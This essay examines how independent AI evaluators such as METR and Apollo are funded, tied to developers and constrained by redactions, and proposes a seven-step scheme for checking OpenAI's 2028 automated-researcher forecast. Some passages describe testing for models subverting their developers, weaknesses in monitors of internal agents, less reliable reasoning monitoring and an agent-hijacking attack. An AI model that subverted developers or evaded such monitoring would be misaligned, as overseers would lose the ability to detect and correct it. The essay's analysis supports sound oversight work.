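### Control over publication

Shortly before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. Another said evaluators and developers kept disagreeing because information about how a model works can be necessary for judging its risks and also valuable to competitors.

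Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to terms that give them less control than they had reportedly sought. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings, and OpenAI agreed not to demand cuts from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. Neither concession prevents a company from removing the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in the report. Readers must then trust the evaluator's judgement, so the evaluator's own ties matter more than they would if anyone could inspect the evidence.

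Reviewers can help readers judge a redacted report by stating whether the redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that none was, except where noted. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had to state that some of the redacted information was important.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

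OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason was that they had in some way shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. All three researchers criticised the November agreements, saying their structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

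One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

Dismissed employees may have a grievance, but they also know how OpenAI works from the inside. Balesni's account of the negotiations fits the limited access that OpenAI later announced, but it does not establish why OpenAI dismissed him. If the three did break reasonable confidentiality rules, their dismissal would not show that OpenAI wanted to suppress criticism.

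The dismissals could still make the assessments less informative. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outside researchers may be reluctant to speak to Apollo, even with approval. OpenAI could reduce this reluctance by publishing clear rules on what employees can tell an assessor without risking their jobs.

### METR's donors and free tokens

METR is the only evaluator working with both developers, so its finances matter more than any other evaluator's. METR says it relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI developers or donations made at their direction. METR's *Updates* records about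 $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR accepts free tokens from developers. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and developers normally charge for them. METR describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they are partly a payment in kind. With $71 million in funding commitments, METR could probably buy some of these tokens itself, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

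In the inequality K > p × R, METR's K is mostly the loss of access. Its R includes the trust of donors who support it because it is independent of developers. METR therefore has less reason to approve a bad claim than a paid auditor, but it still has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Personal ties are harder to measure. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022. She said she had been one of its most openly critical employees, so her time there might make her harsh towards OpenAI as easily as lenient. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR also employs former Anthropic and Google DeepMind employees. Some of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. David Sacks, a technology adviser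 to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and to disclosing, in its reports on companies, any that remain. A cooling-off period like the one for American auditors would go further by limiting moves between evaluators and developers. It would also make hiring harder in a field this small, because many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models learned to do so at one of the developers.

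Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Donations can stop, and an evaluator without enough money cannot do thorough work. But S&P's bond ratings rose when issuers began paying for them, which is a reason not to copy that payment model.

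### What repeated reviews do to METR's judgement

METR has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since at least March 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of them done in partnership with a developer. Nine of the 12 covered OpenAI models and five covered Anthropic models, including two that covered both. The other three, done without a company's involvement, covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

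METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and did the same at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both tests found new weaknesses.

This repeated work ties METR to the developers it checks. The Chinese merger result concerns ties between verifiers, so it gives no reason to trust METR more. Research on how long auditors serve is more relevant, and its findings on long service were mostly reassuring. But those auditors depended on fees, which METR refuses, and they signed standard reports on audited accounts, while METR is still working out how to do its assessments.

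METR's own record is better evidence. After several reviews of Anthropic, it still criticised both the February and the August risk reports. A verifier that had become reluctant to offend its client would be unlikely to publish either criticism. What METR had learned about the company probably also helped it make them.

The record is less reassuring about what METR might have missed. METR's reviews of the two companies depend on information the companies agree to provide, and nobody has assigned a second team to repeat a sample of its work, as back-checkers did in Gujarat. METR's familiarity with the companies could also affect which questions it asks, and readers could not detect this from its answers.

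The merger result could apply to METR and Redwood Research, which have worked together at OpenAI, and to METR and Apollo if they came to rely on each other's findings there. Two favourable reports would then be weaker evidence than two separate checks. Their present tasks differ enough that each report would mostly support a different claim.

### Government institutes and rules on independence

Government institutes earn no fees from developers and don't need future contracts from them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. In one test, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents.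 The full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach.

That is a specific failure with a measured success rate, and OpenAI fixed the product because of it. But the account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to publicise a collaboration that ended well. The agreements are also voluntary, so the institutes need developers' permission, just as METR does. A government may have its own reasons to be lenient with a national industry.

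The institutes are not fully separate from the other evaluators either. The UK's AI Security Institute helps fund METR and also works with it as a partner. If the two reached the same conclusion about a model, that could be because they had used the same tests. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's rules on AI models, pays METR for technical advice.

Current requirements do little to make developers' evaluators independent. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which NDTV Profit reported at the time is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Each company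 then chose its own assessors and negotiated its own terms with them.

Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models that could pose risks across society. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if they searched early and still found no qualified evaluator. The second exception accounts for how few organisations can do the work, but it also means a shortage of evaluators can excuse a developer from outside testing. Signing is voluntary, although developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

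Audit law is much stricter. Under the SEC's independence test, Accenture would have serious difficulty qualifying as Anthropic's auditor because it sells services built around Claude.

### Present systems or future ones

Most of these checks concern what models do now or did during training, so they don't directly test a developer's forecasts. For example, Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI. Three of them concern whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, and whether models have attempted it during internal use. The fourth, that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, is partly a forecast because OpenAI's safeguards must also work on attempts that have not happened yet.

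Apollo can test how well OpenAI detects subversion by making models attempt it in controlled conditions and counting how many attempts OpenAI detects. If OpenAI detected 95 of 100, that would be good evidence about the models and methods tested, but weaker evidence about next year's models, which might hide their reasoning better. An assessment of safeguards therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a statement of which models it covers.

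In its November report, METR did look ahead, and found no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR added that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in the conclusion. The conclusion resembles, in form, the negative statement about assumptions in an ISAE 3400 report. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the obstacles, as Mowshowitz points out, so readers cannot examine the basis for the conclusion.

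METR also made that forecast itself, and did not approve one that Anthropic had published. To check Anthropic's suggestion that AI could do weeks-long tasks in 2027, METR would have to judge whether the trend behind it was a reasonable basis, and later measure whether the systems could do such tasks. METR's repeated access could help with both. If embedded evaluators monitor Anthropic's index of Claude-led research as planned, later forecasts based on that index will also be easier to judge.

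OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 has no comparable check. METR's task at OpenAI covers behaviour in one training run, Transluce's covers the quality of existing tests, and Goodfire's covers what happens inside models during training. Apollo's four claims concern subversion. None of the four is responsible for judging whether the target is realistic, or for announcing in March 2028 whether OpenAI has met it.

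## How can a developer's forecast be checked when no verifier is fully independent?

Any outsider who checked OpenAI's March 2028 target would depend on the company for access. OpenAI could still get a useful check by splitting the work between several parties and fixing the rules before anyone knows the result. The check would have seven steps:

1. The developer fixes the forecast's terms, date and probability in advance.
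2. It publishes the assumptions behind the forecast.
3. A verifier reports separately on the data, the method and the assumptions.
4. Someone other than the developer or the verifier decides whether the forecast came true.
5. All parties disclose their ties, and the verifier discloses any redactions.
6. Another outsider rechecks a random sample of the evidence.
7. A public record shows how each developer's forecasts and each verifier's approvals turned out.

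Most of these steps already exist in takeover rules or the Gujarat pollution audits, but there is no public example of an AI developer using all seven.

### Turning the target into a forecast

In October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI described an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision".

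Journalists have understood the target differently. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took it to mean an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described a system that could set its own research questions. A system that needs daily supervision might satisfy OpenAI's wording but not Harvey's. One that completes whole projects, but only on questions people give it, would satisfy Harvey's description but not Kahn's.

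For example, outsiders could check a forecast that, by 31 March 2028, one OpenAI system will complete at least 25 of 50 research projects, each of which would take a skilled researcher about a month. The system would get a one-page question and a fixed computing budget, and people could intervene at most twice per project. Researchers outside OpenAI would choose the projects, keep them secret until the test, and judge the results against criteria they wrote beforehand. Other numbers would also work, as long as OpenAI committed to them early.

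The forecast also needs a probability, because "plausible" could mean 20% or 80%.

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe, so the terms of its forecast must say how to score a pause. Counting a pause as a miss would give OpenAI a reason not to pause, but cancelling the forecast would let it pause to escape a miss. OpenAI could avoid this problem by separately estimating the chance of a pause long enough to prevent success and the chance of success without one. If these are 20% and 60%, the overall probability of success is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

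The terms must also define what counts as a pause. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Someone could fairly call this a pause on Astra, but hardly a pause in OpenAI's research.

### What the verifier would report on

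The most important assumptions concern computing power, money and oversight. The median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents cost about $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up 62% from September, according to a November report by OpenAI. If the 2028 target depends on spending continuing to rise, OpenAI should state how large a rise it assumes. It should also separate the assumptions it can influence, such as its research budget, from those it can't, such as the supply of chips, as UK takeover rules require for profit forecasts.

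Oversight is on the list because Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. Kahn reports that one of OpenAI's main monitoring methods, reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, is becoming less reliable. OpenAI should therefore publish how it expects to supervise an automated researcher, and whether it would postpone the date if it couldn't.

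The November report shows why the verifier should give separate opinions on data, method and assumptions. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

To approve the data, a verifier would confirm that the task records were complete and that experienced researchers agreed with OpenAI's ratings. The method could still be misleading, because success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. If those were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the work, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to 57% even if the agents had not improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour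 research tasks* also points out that OpenAI's activity figures do not show that scientific progress is faster.

Even if the data and method are sound, the forecast still assumes that agents that improve at one-day tasks will soon manage month-long projects. A verifier could reasonably approve the data, approve the method with reservations, and decline to give an opinion on the assumptions. Readers would learn more from those three judgments than from a single approval of the whole forecast.

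### Who decides in March 2028

OpenAI judged for itself whether it had reached its research-intern target. It should name someone else now to judge whether it reaches the 2028 target. The forecast's verifier would be a poor choice, since a failed forecast would cast doubt on the verifier's earlier approval.

No candidate is free of ties. All four of OpenAI's assessors have dealings with the company, and Epoch AI received funding from it for FrontierMath. Choosing verifiers by lottery would help. Suppose OpenAI and its critics agree on a list of 30 qualified researchers, 9 of whom would favour OpenAI. If OpenAI picked a panel of three from the list, it could get a favourable majority every time, whereas a panel drawn by lot would have one about 21% of the time.

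The panel also needs a rule for missing evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that AI auditors follow financial auditors in drawing adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In this case, the forecast would count as a miss if OpenAI withheld what the panel needed to judge it.

A start-up investor writing in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide which legitimate secrets to keep out of the public version. That version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. The investor offers no evidence that this works, but it would take the decision away from the developer, which has the most to hide.

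### Rechecking a random sample

Another outsider should recheck some of the records behind the verifier's opinion on the data. A small sample can be enough. If OpenAI had wrongly counted 10% of its unaided successes, someone who examined 30 of them at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. They would need to examine about 200 successes to estimate the error rate to within about 4 percentage points.

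The rechecker must draw the sample from the complete log, because a sample that OpenAI selected could leave out the doubtful cases. Rerunning a task also requires the same version of the model.

### Keeping score

If the public record counted only successes, developers could improve their records by setting easy targets. The Brier score avoids this by grading the probability a forecaster gave. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it didn't. The overall score is the average across forecasts, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

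| Forecast | Stated probability | Came true? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| C | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.14. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If OpenAI privately believes its target has a 70% chance of success, it can expect a score of 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.27 if it says 95%. But this only helps if OpenAI cares enough about its score, and a company trying to impress investors may accept a worse score in 2028 in exchange for a higher share price today.

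Verifiers could also give their own probabilities, separately from their reports. If OpenAI said 70% and the verifier said 40%, readers would see the verifier's doubt, which a signed approval would hide. The record should include how many verifiers the developer approached and any refusals, so that readers can tell whether the developer kept looking until one approved.

### Why a record takes decades

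In the Chinese mergers, the hit rate was about 69% with a repeated partnership and 59% without one. Suppose a researcher wanted to know whether one group of AI verifiers had a similar advantage over another. The number of forecasts needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, the usual significance level. The figure 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting the difference if it is real. With hit rates of 0.69 and 0.59:

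n = 7.84 × (0.214 + 0.242) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 360

A standard correction for working with whole numbers of successes raises this to about 380. Some forecasts will be impossible to resolve, so a researcher should plan for about 400 in each group. At 12 forecasts a year, one verifier would need 33 years to supply one group. Even the merger study had too few observations, with about 330 in one group and 260 in the other.

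### What a dozen forecasts can show

Developers could quickly build a short track record by publishing smaller forecasts that come due before the large one. The unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose by 22 percentage points in seven months. At that rate, it would reach about 51% in March 2027. OpenAI could publish its own estimate for that date, with a range, and repeat this each quarter. Forecasting three measures each quarter for four quarters would give 12 results before March 2028.

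Recording the size of each error, not just hits and misses, makes a small sample of forecasts more informative. If a developer's errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 12 forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 18 points.

Probabilities can expose serious overconfidence. Suppose a developer gives each of 12 forecasts a 90% chance, and only six come true. If the probabilities were right and the forecasts independent, six or fewer would come true only about once in 1,800 tries. The developer's Brier score would be 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

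Forecasts about the same system tend to succeed or fail together, so 12 of them may contain no more information than five or six independent ones. Accurate short-range forecasts are also only limited evidence that long-range forecasts are honest, as the stock analysts' growth forecasts showed.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a leading AI developer state how much confidence it supports, using AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from 1 to 4. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

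| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing the system from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents and interviews | Cherry-picked results and sloppy safety work | Long-running concealment and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
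| AAL-3, high | Years, with access to all models and relevant staff | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged that the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

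AAL-2 would be a sensible minimum for the 2028 target. Auditors at this level rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, so they could catch OpenAI if it published only its best results. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but OpenAI's control over which staff Apollo interviews is a serious weakness.

The levels describe confidence in what a company is doing now. Their example conclusions cover matters such as whether a company followed its release rules, not forecasts. An auditor could reach AAL-4 on the data behind the 2028 target and still have little idea whether OpenAI will meet it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, which would suit forecasts well. For example, if OpenAI lost half its expected computing power, an approval of its assumptions should lapse immediately.

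### Rules on equity and revenue

Under the same proposal, lead auditors could not hold direct equity in the company they audit, while other team members would have to disclose theirs. The rule for them is looser because many AI experts hold shares from past jobs and can't easily sell shares in private companies. Recent employees of a developer could work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit.

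Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client for a material share of their revenue. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose only income was equal fees from three developers would get 33% from each. To stay below 15%, it would need at least seven equal clients, and there may not be seven leading developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit. A higher limit would be practical but would permit the dependence that the rule is meant to prevent.

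Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the proposal, and their organisations could gain from more auditing. Even so, the proposal calls for someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the higher levels, and for progress towards alternative payment models by the end of 2026.

### The AEF-1 disclosure standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

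These disclosures can be very useful. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports on SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra's abilities in biology. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, although AEF-1 notes that an evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of the test and ended up with four days. A reader who knows this can give a reassuring result less weight, but the disclosure did not get SecureBio more time.

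Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists several gaps in the AEF-1 standard. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could comply while negotiating a job with the developer it was testing. The standard also does too little about family and friends, does not address an evaluator's hope of future access, and does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

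The Forum could close most of these gaps by adding questions. NPR reports that METR already discloses somewhat more than company payments. METR acknowledged that some staff on a project had close personal relationships with AI company employees, and that its access to unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. Banning all such ties would be much harder. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

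Some of the ties are between evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one METR board member was formerly a founding adviser at Transluce. Readers of both organisations' reports should know about this tie, though it doesn't show that the two coordinate their findings on OpenAI.

### A fund that picks the evaluator

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. It estimates this at $10–50 million for each leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period.

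By the cost estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, $10 million would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits. The fund's power to choose the evaluator is at least as important as the money, because it prevents the developer from picking a lenient one.

The developers paying into the fund would still all benefit from lenient evaluators, even though they compete with each other. They should therefore have no control over the nonprofit's board and no right to cut their contributions after a bad report. The proposal would also let industry give advice, which could give developers influence.

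The fund would also do little for METR, which already refuses money from developers and depends on them mainly for access. Paying evaluators centrally would achieve little if a developer could turn away the fund's chosen evaluator, or give it four days. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that evaluators need sufficient access, but a voluntary fund can't compel developers to grant it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a law.

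### Government-licensed verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit run by Andrew Freedman, promotes independent verification organisations. Under its plan, the government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose to seek certification, which would give them partial protection from lawsuits. A verification organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

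Freedman argues for competing verifiers by pointing to the weaknesses of the alternatives. Fathom argues that AI develops too fast and is too technical for most government regulators, and that private companies have too little incentive to serve the public. Competing verifiers would have a reason to develop better tests. CNBC-TV18's *Inside the conversations that shape India's AI future* reports that Freedman also believes verification will help the industry, because people will adopt less AI if they don't trust it.

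In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl replies that the verifiers would compete for developers' business by being fast, cheap and lenient. He compares them to the rating agencies that approved packages of risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified the agencies, but banks could take their business to a more lenient one, and any penalties came years later. He adds that governments have avoided closing large accounting firms because so few would remain. A government might be just as reluctant to close one of only a few AI verifiers.

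The disagreement is about whether the threat of losing a licence outweighs the verifier's incentive to win the next contract. In the inequality K > p × R, the threat makes R very large, since the verifier could lose its whole business. But p is small if the harm comes late or is hard to trace to a bad certificate. The lawsuit protection also makes certificates more valuable, so developers would have more reason to seek a lenient verifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

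Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Verifiers could then compete on accuracy instead, as Gujarat's auditors did for a bonus, so Scholl goes too far in objecting that random assignment would destroy the competition meant to improve the tests. A similar bonus could work for a report on how a model behaves today, which someone else can retest within weeks, but it would work poorly for a 2028 forecast, which can't be checked that soon.

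### Which lessons from finance apply

The strongest finding from finance was that verifiers give more favourable opinions when the party they judge pays them. Nothing about AI weakens the reasons for this, so it should also apply to evaluators that developers pay. Long-range forecasts should be more biased than short-range ones, as they are in finance, because developers have even more freedom than companies to decide later what their forecasts meant. Approvals from closely linked verifiers should count for less than approvals from separate ones, unless there is evidence that the link improves their work.

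The shortage of evaluators undermines some of the remedies. According to Freedman, the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and fewer can test for a specific danger such as help with biological weapons. Choosing at random among three connected evaluators offers little protection. An evaluator also cannot easily rely on other clients for its independence, as a large audit firm can. If it works with two developers and one shuts it out, it loses half its access. But scarcity gives the best-known evaluators some power, because a developer that dropped METR after a critical report would attract attention.

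The large financial studies compared hundreds of mergers and thousands of share offerings. Researchers can't do the same for AI developers because only a few companies build the most advanced AI. People will have to judge each developer mostly on its own record and the quality of its evidence.

AI systems also change faster than the businesses auditors examine. A system that passed a test last month may behave differently today, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out. A verifier that was right about the models of 2026 may know much less about those of 2028, so old results should count for less in its record. Years of experience with a client are worth less too, although knowing where its staff tend to make mistakes probably stays useful.

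AI developers can make some of their own forecasts come true, as sellers in Chinese mergers could by working harder to meet their profit promises. That extra effort helps the buyer. But if OpenAI faced a penalty for missing its 2028 target, it might rush to finish an automated researcher before it could control one. Penalties for missing capability targets would therefore be dangerous, even though they make sense for profit promises. It would be safer to score OpenAI's stated probabilities, and to reward or penalize it only for the accuracy of its data and the strength of its safeguards.

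A developer that predicts its next model won't reach a dangerous level of ability is more likely to appear right if it tests the model less thoroughly. Someone else should choose the tests for such forecasts.
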